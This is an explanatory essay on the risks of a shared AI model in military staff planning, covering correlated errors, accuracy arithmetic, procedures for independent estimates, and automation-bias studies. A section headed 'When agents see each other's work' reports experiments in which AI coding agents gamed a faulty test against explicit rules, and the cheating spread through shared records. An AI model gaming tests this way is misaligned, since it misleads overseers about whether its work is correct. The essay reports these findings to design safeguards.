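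Some applicants do gain from the shared algorithm. The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people find work whether firms share an algorithm or use separate ones. But an applicant who gets one offer under the shared algorithm gets an offer from every firm and can choose their favourite. If the shared and separate estimates are equally noisy, every applicant is at least as likely to get their first choice under the shared algorithm. Some good applicants are still less likely to get any job.

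The shared algorithm also helps people who can't submit many applications, because applying to more firms doesn't improve anyone's chance of being hired. When firms judge independently instead, each extra application is another chance of a lucky high score.

### What carries over to a headquarters

A fresh opinion is also valuable when a staff picks more than one item from the same list. Suppose it ranks crossing sites and uses the first as its main crossing and the second as the alternate. If the ranking is based on an old set of bridge reports, both sites may be unusable for the same reason, so the alternate should come from a separate ranking.

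Peng and Garg's result about applications also has a military counterpart. A brigade that asks three sections for extra engineers has three chances of getting an overgenerous answer if each section judges the need separately, but only one if all three use the same assessment.

Other assumptions fit a headquarters badly. Firms compete for candidates, while staff sections work on one plan. Firms also choose their own tools, but a commander can order a section to use a different source, so a headquarters doesn't have to stay in an arrangement that leaves everyone worse off. It could still end up in one if each section picks the model that works best for it.

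The hiring models also add up the value of separate hires. One firm's bad hire doesn't reduce the value of another's good one, but an excellent fuel plan is useless to a division whose bridge has collapsed. The small losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples therefore don't show how large the losses in a headquarters would be. Peng and Garg's result for many firms doesn't apply directly either, because an applicant needs only one high estimate to get a job, while a plan usually needs every section's approval.

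Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, and Hedden now argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. They point out that people's errors are correlated too, and that one system can pool many separate evaluations. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms did best when they all used the average of their separate estimates. Firms did slightly worse when each used only its own estimate, and worst when they all shared a single ordinary estimate.

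A headquarters can therefore have both a common picture and independent checks if the staff builds the picture from separate estimates. Somebody still has to make those estimates, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that this may be too much work. The common picture should also show where the estimates disagreed. If one section puts a bridge's limit at 50 tonnes and another at 70, a map marked only "60 tonnes" leaves out their disagreement, which is the best reason to send an engineer.

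Hedden and Raghavan worry most that a group sharing one record may stop trying options too early. Suppose a division's first two night crossings fail through bad luck, and the shared system then ranks night crossings last for every brigade. Brigades with separate records might have tried again and found that they work. In simulations of 1,000 choices between two options, groups with separate records identified the better option more often than groups sharing one. A headquarters makes far fewer comparable choices, so it may learn too slowly for this difference to matter much within one campaign.

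### A break-even sum

The averaging formula given earlier shows how accurate a single model must be to match several people. With five officers and an error correlation of 0.2, the error variance of their average, as a share of one officer's, is

0.2 + (1 − 0.2)/5 = 0.36.

The typical error of the officers' average is the square root of that, or 60% of one officer's. If each officer is typically off by 10 tonnes on a bridge's load limit, as in the earlier example, a single unbiased model must typically be off by less than 6 tonnes to beat their average.

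The more strongly the officers' errors are correlated, the larger a model's typical error can be while still matching the accuracy of their average. The table gives the largest such error as a percentage of one officer's typical error.

| Correlation between officers' errors | Three officers | Five officers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 92% |

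If a model's typical error is m times one officer's, it matches the average of five officers' estimates when the correlation between the officers' errors is (5m² − 1)/4. A model with 80% of one officer's error beats the five if that correlation is above 0.55. The threshold falls to 0.36 at 70% and 0.06 at 50%. A very accurate model will therefore beat almost any small group of people on this measure.

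Bias can change whether the model or the officers' average is more accurate. If the model's estimates vary by 4 tonnes but are also 5 tonnes too high on average, its typical error is √(4² + 5²) = 6.4 tonnes, which is larger than the 6 tonnes for an unbiased average of the officers' estimates. If the officers share the same 5-tonne bias, the typical error of their average rises to √(6² + 5²) = 7.8 tonnes, and the model is more accurate.

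A shared model can make a staff's combined estimate less accurate even if it makes each officer's own estimate more accurate. Suppose all five officers start using the same model, and each one's typical error falls from 10 tonnes to 7. If the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the typical error of their average rises from 6 tonnes to 6.4.

A headquarters can often use both. If the model and the officers' average are each off by 6 tonnes and their errors are unrelated, averaging the two reduces the typical error to 4.2 tonnes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 5.2 tonnes. But the officers have to make their estimates without the model, so the headquarters loses the time the model was supposed to save.

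### When average accuracy is the wrong test

The break-even sum assumes the goal is to reduce errors on average. That suits fuel forecasts, where a small error each day does only a little harm. It doesn't suit decisions where one undetected mistake can be disastrous. Cohen and colleagues treat average error and shared failure separately in their mathematics, with one requirement for each model's accuracy and another for the chance that every model fails on the same case.

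Suppose a headquarters makes 1,000 decisions. One shared model is wrong on 20 of them, and nobody notices because every section uses it and there is no other estimate to compare. Three separate sources are each wrong on 50, but all three give the same wrong answer on only 5. If the staff investigates every disagreement and finds the right answer, 5 mistakes get through instead of 20, even though each source is wrong 2.5 times as often as the model.

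The three sources make 150 errors between them, of which 15 belong to the 5 shared mistakes. That leaves up to 135 decisions on which the sources disagree. At two hours per investigation, the staff spends up to 270 hours to prevent 15 mistakes, or up to 18 hours per mistake. That is far too long to spend preventing a wrong road name on a briefing slide, but well worth it to keep tanks off a bridge that can't carry them.

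Enemy deception makes the average even less useful. Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that Chinese forces would try to feed false data to an AI-enabled staff. One system is easier to defend than three, but an attacker who gets into it reaches every staff section at once.

Jensen and Strohmeyer also make an exception to their preference for the Adaptive Staff. They cite the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders in the Cuban Missile Crisis and argue that human discretion is an irreplaceable safeguard early in a blockade, when a local action could start a wider war. Their argument rests on the possible consequences of a decision, so a headquarters can apply it to its other decisions.

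### Sorting the decisions

The staff can sort decisions by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it in time, and how long the commander can wait.

| Harm from a mistake | Can the staff undo it in time? | Time for a separate estimate? | What to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Either | Either | One model, with occasional spot checks |
| Serious | Yes | Either | One model, and someone watching for a named sign that it was wrong |
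| Serious | No | Yes | At least two estimates from separate sources, one of them made without the model |
| Serious | No | No | One model, with a direct check of the fact that matters most, or an option that doesn't depend on that fact |

Sorting decisions by harm alone would send too many of them to the slow checks. A faulty fuel schedule can be serious, but if trucks leave every six hours and drivers report what they deliver, the logistics section can correct it before the tanks run out of fuel. If the tanks are sent across a bridge that is too weak, nobody can correct the mistake in time.

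The time available is how long the commander can wait and still act, regardless of how fast the model answers. In the river-crossing example, enemy reserves could reach the road bridge in ten hours and the crossing takes eight, so the commander has two hours to decide. That is too short to prepare several full plans, but long enough for a nearby engineer to inspect the piers. If no engineer can get there, the commander could use the downstream site, which doesn't depend on the bridge's rating. That site leaves four hours to decide, because the reserves need twenty hours to reach it and the crossing takes sixteen.

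## Keeping estimates separate during planning

A staff has to make separate estimates for its most serious decisions during ordinary planning, while AI products are already circulating. An officer who has read the model's answer can't easily disregard it, so it matters whether officers make their own estimates before or after they see it.

### One planning cycle

The procedure has six steps. The times are rough and assume officers work in parallel. A staff should replace them with its own after a trial run.

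| Step | Full version | Small staff with an hour |
|---|---|---|
| List the assumptions on which the plan fails | 30 minutes, about five assumptions | 5 minutes, three at most |
| Have officers estimate each from raw reports | 2 hours | 20 minutes, one report or radio call each |
| Run the AI estimates separately | During the officers' work | During the officers' work, in two fresh sessions |
| Compare the results in a table | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
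| Investigate disagreements | Up to 2 hours | 20 minutes, on the most dangerous one |
| Brief the commander | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |

The full version takes up to five hours. In the river-crossing example, the commander has two hours to decide about the road bridge, so only the one-hour version fits.

An assumption belongs on the list if the commander would choose a different plan after learning it was false. The staff writes beside each assumption the value at which the plan fails. For example, the road bridge has to carry 60 tonnes. If the enemy reserves are ten hours away and planning takes one hour, the division has nine hours to cross. It is quickest for the commander to name the assumptions, but the staff is more likely to find something only one person has noticed if each officer writes a list alone before the lists are merged. A model can suggest additions once the officers have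 finished.

Each assumption then goes to a named officer who did not write the plan. The officer works from raw reports, such as an inspection sheet or a patrol's radio message, and does not read AI summaries. The best choice is someone who knows the subject well, especially if they may have already seen the AI's answer. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings made inexperienced readers much more suspicious of harmless scans but had no such effect on very experienced readers.

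The officer writes down the estimate, a range, a level of confidence, and the source with its date. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to switch to the AI's, so a hesitant officer's estimate may be lost unless it is written down. "No basis for an estimate" is also a valid entry. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which, when people could get AI advice, "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The AI must have been wrong on most of those questions, so the drop in accuracy isn't typical, but people were more confident in bad answers.

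While the officers work, someone else puts the same questions to the model, varying the documents, the model or both between runs. For a fact about a particular place, varying the documents usually helps more than varying the model. Each run starts in a fresh session, without earlier AI products, the other runs' answers or the officers' estimates, because people and models can echo each other's answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, studied 70 doctors using a customised GPT-4. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them first, and 3% of the time when it had not.

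Some staff software passes work from one agent to the next. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a prototype from the Army's staff college in which Claude acts as chief of staff and gives tasks to eight section agents. Its instructions require it to task intelligence before manoeuvre, because the planners need a picture of the threat. This order is sensible for drafting a plan, but an error about the enemy could reach every later agent. A staff can keep the order for drafting and still ask the listed questions separately beforehand.

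Suppose the one-hour version produces these results.

| Assumption | Plan fails if | Officer's estimate | Two AI estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge's load limit | Below 60 tonnes | 40, from the September inspection | 70 and 70, from the March report |
| Arrival of enemy reserves | Under 9 hours | 10 hours, from a patrol this morning | 12 and 14 hours, from road distances |
| Time to cross | Over 9 hours | No basis, as nobody has timed it at night | 8 and 8 hours, from one planning table |

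The staff should investigate the bridge first, because its estimates fall on both sides of the value at which the plan fails. The estimates for the reserves also differ, but the plan works with any of them, so that disagreement can wait. The two estimates of crossing time agree only because they come from the same planning table, so the staff has no independent check on that figure.

The staff should find out why estimates differ before combining them. The three bridge estimates average exactly 60 tonnes, just enough for a tank, but no inspection supports that figure. The investigator asks each estimator for their source and its date. The staff can then check the disputed fact directly, give the raw reports to a third person who hasn't seen the earlier answers, or choose an option that doesn't depend on the fact. Hospitals already work this way in routine breast screening, where two radiologists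 typically read each case independently and go to arbitration if they disagree, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*.

The commander needs about two sentences on each assumption. A briefer might say, "The bridge will take 40 tonnes, according to the engineers' September inspection, which they confirmed by radio. Two AI estimates of 70 tonnes came from an older report." If an officer still disagrees, the briefer gives that officer's name and reason, and says what evidence would settle the matter. The staff keep the original estimates on file unchanged so they can score them later.

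### Judging before or after the AI

The best evidence for separate work is *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which compared two arrangements using ten sets of recorded decisions on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. In one, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, a person and the AI judged separately, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. Separate judgements led to the right answer more often in all ten sets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

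The advantage of separate judgement came from cases where the AI was right. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, separate judgement did about 12 points worse than advice. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, because people working alone tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* similarly notes that arbitration of eye scans can correct an AI's error only if the human readers don't share it. A staff should therefore settle disagreements with new evidence where it can, rather than a vote. Tie-breaks came up in 22% to 49% of cases, so a staff with five assumptions might have one or two to investigate.

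It is less clear whether one person who will see the advice anyway should answer before or after seeing it. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer first, 82% when they answered first and 75% without AI. The three-point gap could be due to chance, but on final diagnoses and next steps the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. The model alone scored higher than either group, so deferring to it usually helped.

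Deferring to a model leads to errors when the model is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9% and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%, although all of them had training in AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. People who answer first can still be misled. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors answered first and then used the AI's suggestions to correct between 35% and 47% of their mistakes, but they also gave up some correct diagnoses. On the hardest questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a wrong AI answer adopted it more often than not. People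 who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answer avoided this.

The time available can reverse the effect. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted town and asked them to write an essay on whether to accept the polluter's offer. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and judging sources.

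| Access to GPT-4o | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Starting with the AI helped people who had ten minutes. People who had thirty minutes tended to do better if they started alone, although the differences between individual groups could be due to chance. An officer with little time shouldn't work through a whole plan alone, so the one-hour procedure gives each officer twenty minutes for a single question.

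Starting with the AI also narrowed what people wrote. The extra twenty minutes brought them at most 0.3 more arguments that the model hadn't offered, compared with about two for those who started alone. Experiments on creative work found a similar narrowing. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) found that people's metaphors became more alike when an AI supplied the ideas. When people supplied the ideas and the AI polished their explanations, the ideas stayed about as varied as without AI, but the wording became more alike. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), greater use of AI raised the average quality of the work but reduced its variety. Variety is a goal in creative writing, whereas in a staff estimate it helps only if accuracy doesn't suffer. Still, these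 results suggest that an officer can safely use AI to tidy the prose of an estimate after recording the judgement.

### When agents see each other's work

AI agents can also copy each other. Vaid (2026) showed this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. Their instructions prohibited code designed to get around a test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. Some agents cheated by returning the answer that the faulty test expected.

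Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so the effect depends on the model.

Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats still cheated. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat worked much better before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted.

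These rates don't apply directly to honest mistakes. Agents had something to gain by copying the cheat, because it passed a test that correct work failed, but they gain nothing by copying a wrong bridge rating. However, copying the cheat broke an explicit rule, while repeating a wrong rating breaks none, so an agent has less reason to hesitate. Vaid's experiments can't show which difference matters more. A headquarters could test this by planting a wrong figure in one agent's estimate and counting how often other agents repeat it, with and without access to that estimate.

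The experiments support some simple precautions. Staff should not label an estimate "approved" until someone has checked it against the raw source, and should send out corrections before approval. Starting fresh sessions is also worthwhile. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. Removing rejected estimates from shared folders also seems prudent, though Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat stops it from spreading.

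### AI reviewers and devil's advocates

An AI reviewer is useful for checks that need only the documents it is given. It can redo the arithmetic, compare the fuel figures in two sections' estimates and list every number without a dated source. Vaid's reviewer did well at this kind of task because it had both the rule and the offending code. But an AI reviewer can't find evidence missing from its documents, and it may approve mistakes that it shares with the model that wrote the estimate. It should therefore be a different model where possible and should work from the raw reports.

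A reviewer can also improve the balance of an argument. In the essay experiment, people who had 30 minutes and got the AI near the end made about as many arguments as people without it, but split them more evenly between for and against (a gap of 3.4 compared with 4.4). Zhi and colleagues did not tell the model to argue against anyone, so this is only indirect evidence for an AI critic. The staff should ask for specific objections, because asking for general comments may bring flattery. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes Princeton research in which a popular chatbot's usual manner made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

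A devil's advocate is someone the commander assigns to argue against the plan. The role lets a junior officer voice doubts without seeming disloyal, and it can bring out an objection that others were keeping to themselves. But an officer with the same documents as everyone else has no new evidence, and colleagues may discount objections they know the officer was assigned to make. The role is more useful if the officer gets half an hour to search the raw reports for one fact that would change the decision. A model told to play devil's advocate can list ways the plan could fail, but someone still has to check whether any of them is real.

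In Noll and McConnell's exercise, Claude put the chance of an enemy envelopment at 60% to 65% after 40 reports. The students gave more weight than Claude did to bridging equipment on another route, but they let Claude's assessment continue alongside their own to see which one later reports would support. Noll and McConnell don't say who was right, but because the students kept both assessments, they could still learn from the disagreement.

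### Speed and the shared picture

Preparing estimates separately takes time that AI could save. Hauck (2026) describes a war game in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* in which 32 students used one AI agent and a common set of prompts. They played nine turns in a day, at roughly 20 minutes each, compared with about two in an ordinary game. At that pace, an hour spent on separate estimates would take the place of three turns. A staff that uses the hour to try out three more plans may find a better one.

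The delay is shorter if most planning continues while a few officers check the listed assumptions. Three officers working for 20 minutes use one officer-hour, and only the final comparison, investigation and briefing need to delay the decision. Extra turns also help little if the staff assumes the same wrong bridge rating in all of them. The objection is stronger for decisions that are easy to reverse or can't wait, and for facts that change by the minute, since a careful estimate of a moving unit's position may be out of date before the briefing.

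Working separately can also leave staff sections without the shared picture that commanders want. Pfaff describes the aim of the Army's new command systems as a continuous, integrated view that lets staffs work more efficiently. Sections need the same map, clock and orders, or they will waste time on misunderstandings. The procedure withholds only the answers to a few questions, and only until each estimator has written down their own. After that, everyone can see all the estimates, including conflicting ones.

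In practice, staffs may stop keeping their estimates separate. Pfaff cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that people pay less attention as AI becomes more reliable. A former senior military official told Defense One that the demand for new targets grows as a conflict goes on. A staff under that pressure is more likely to keep up a one-hour check of three assumptions than a five-hour procedure. If there isn't time for the check, the commander can remind officers that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases.

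### Warning signs

Identical wording across sections suggests that they used the same AI output, but it doesn't show that they share its judgement. Dong and Yakura found that AI polishing can make different ideas sound alike. Nor does different wording show that sections judged independently. In the essay experiment, at most 15% of people in any group with AI access pasted in the AI's text, but 64% to 94% wrote sentences that overlapped with it. In one of Vaid's experiments, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. Identical omissions are more worrying. If no section mentions refugees on the roads, someone should check whether their templates mention them.

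Two staff sections may disagree less often because they have become more accurate or because their errors have become more correlated. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 32% of questions (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If that falls to 12% and their errors are still unrelated, each section must now be wrong on only about 6%. But if each is still wrong on 20%, the correlation between their errors has risen to about 0.6. The commander can distinguish these cases only by testing the sections against known answers, so the staff should record how often they disagree and keep scoring them on past questions.

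Human estimates that match the model's to the last digit are the clearest sign that someone has skipped the raw reports. A match is stronger evidence for a figure that takes some working out than for one such as a bridge rating, which both may have read from the same inspection sheet. If an officer's own estimate of fuel demand could fall anywhere from 290,000 to 309,000 litres, rounded to the nearest thousand, it would match the model's by chance about one time in 20. Three such matches in a row would happen by chance about once in 8,000 tries. A reviewer can check the log of opened files to see whether the officer read the fuel receipts before the model's answer, after it, or not at all.
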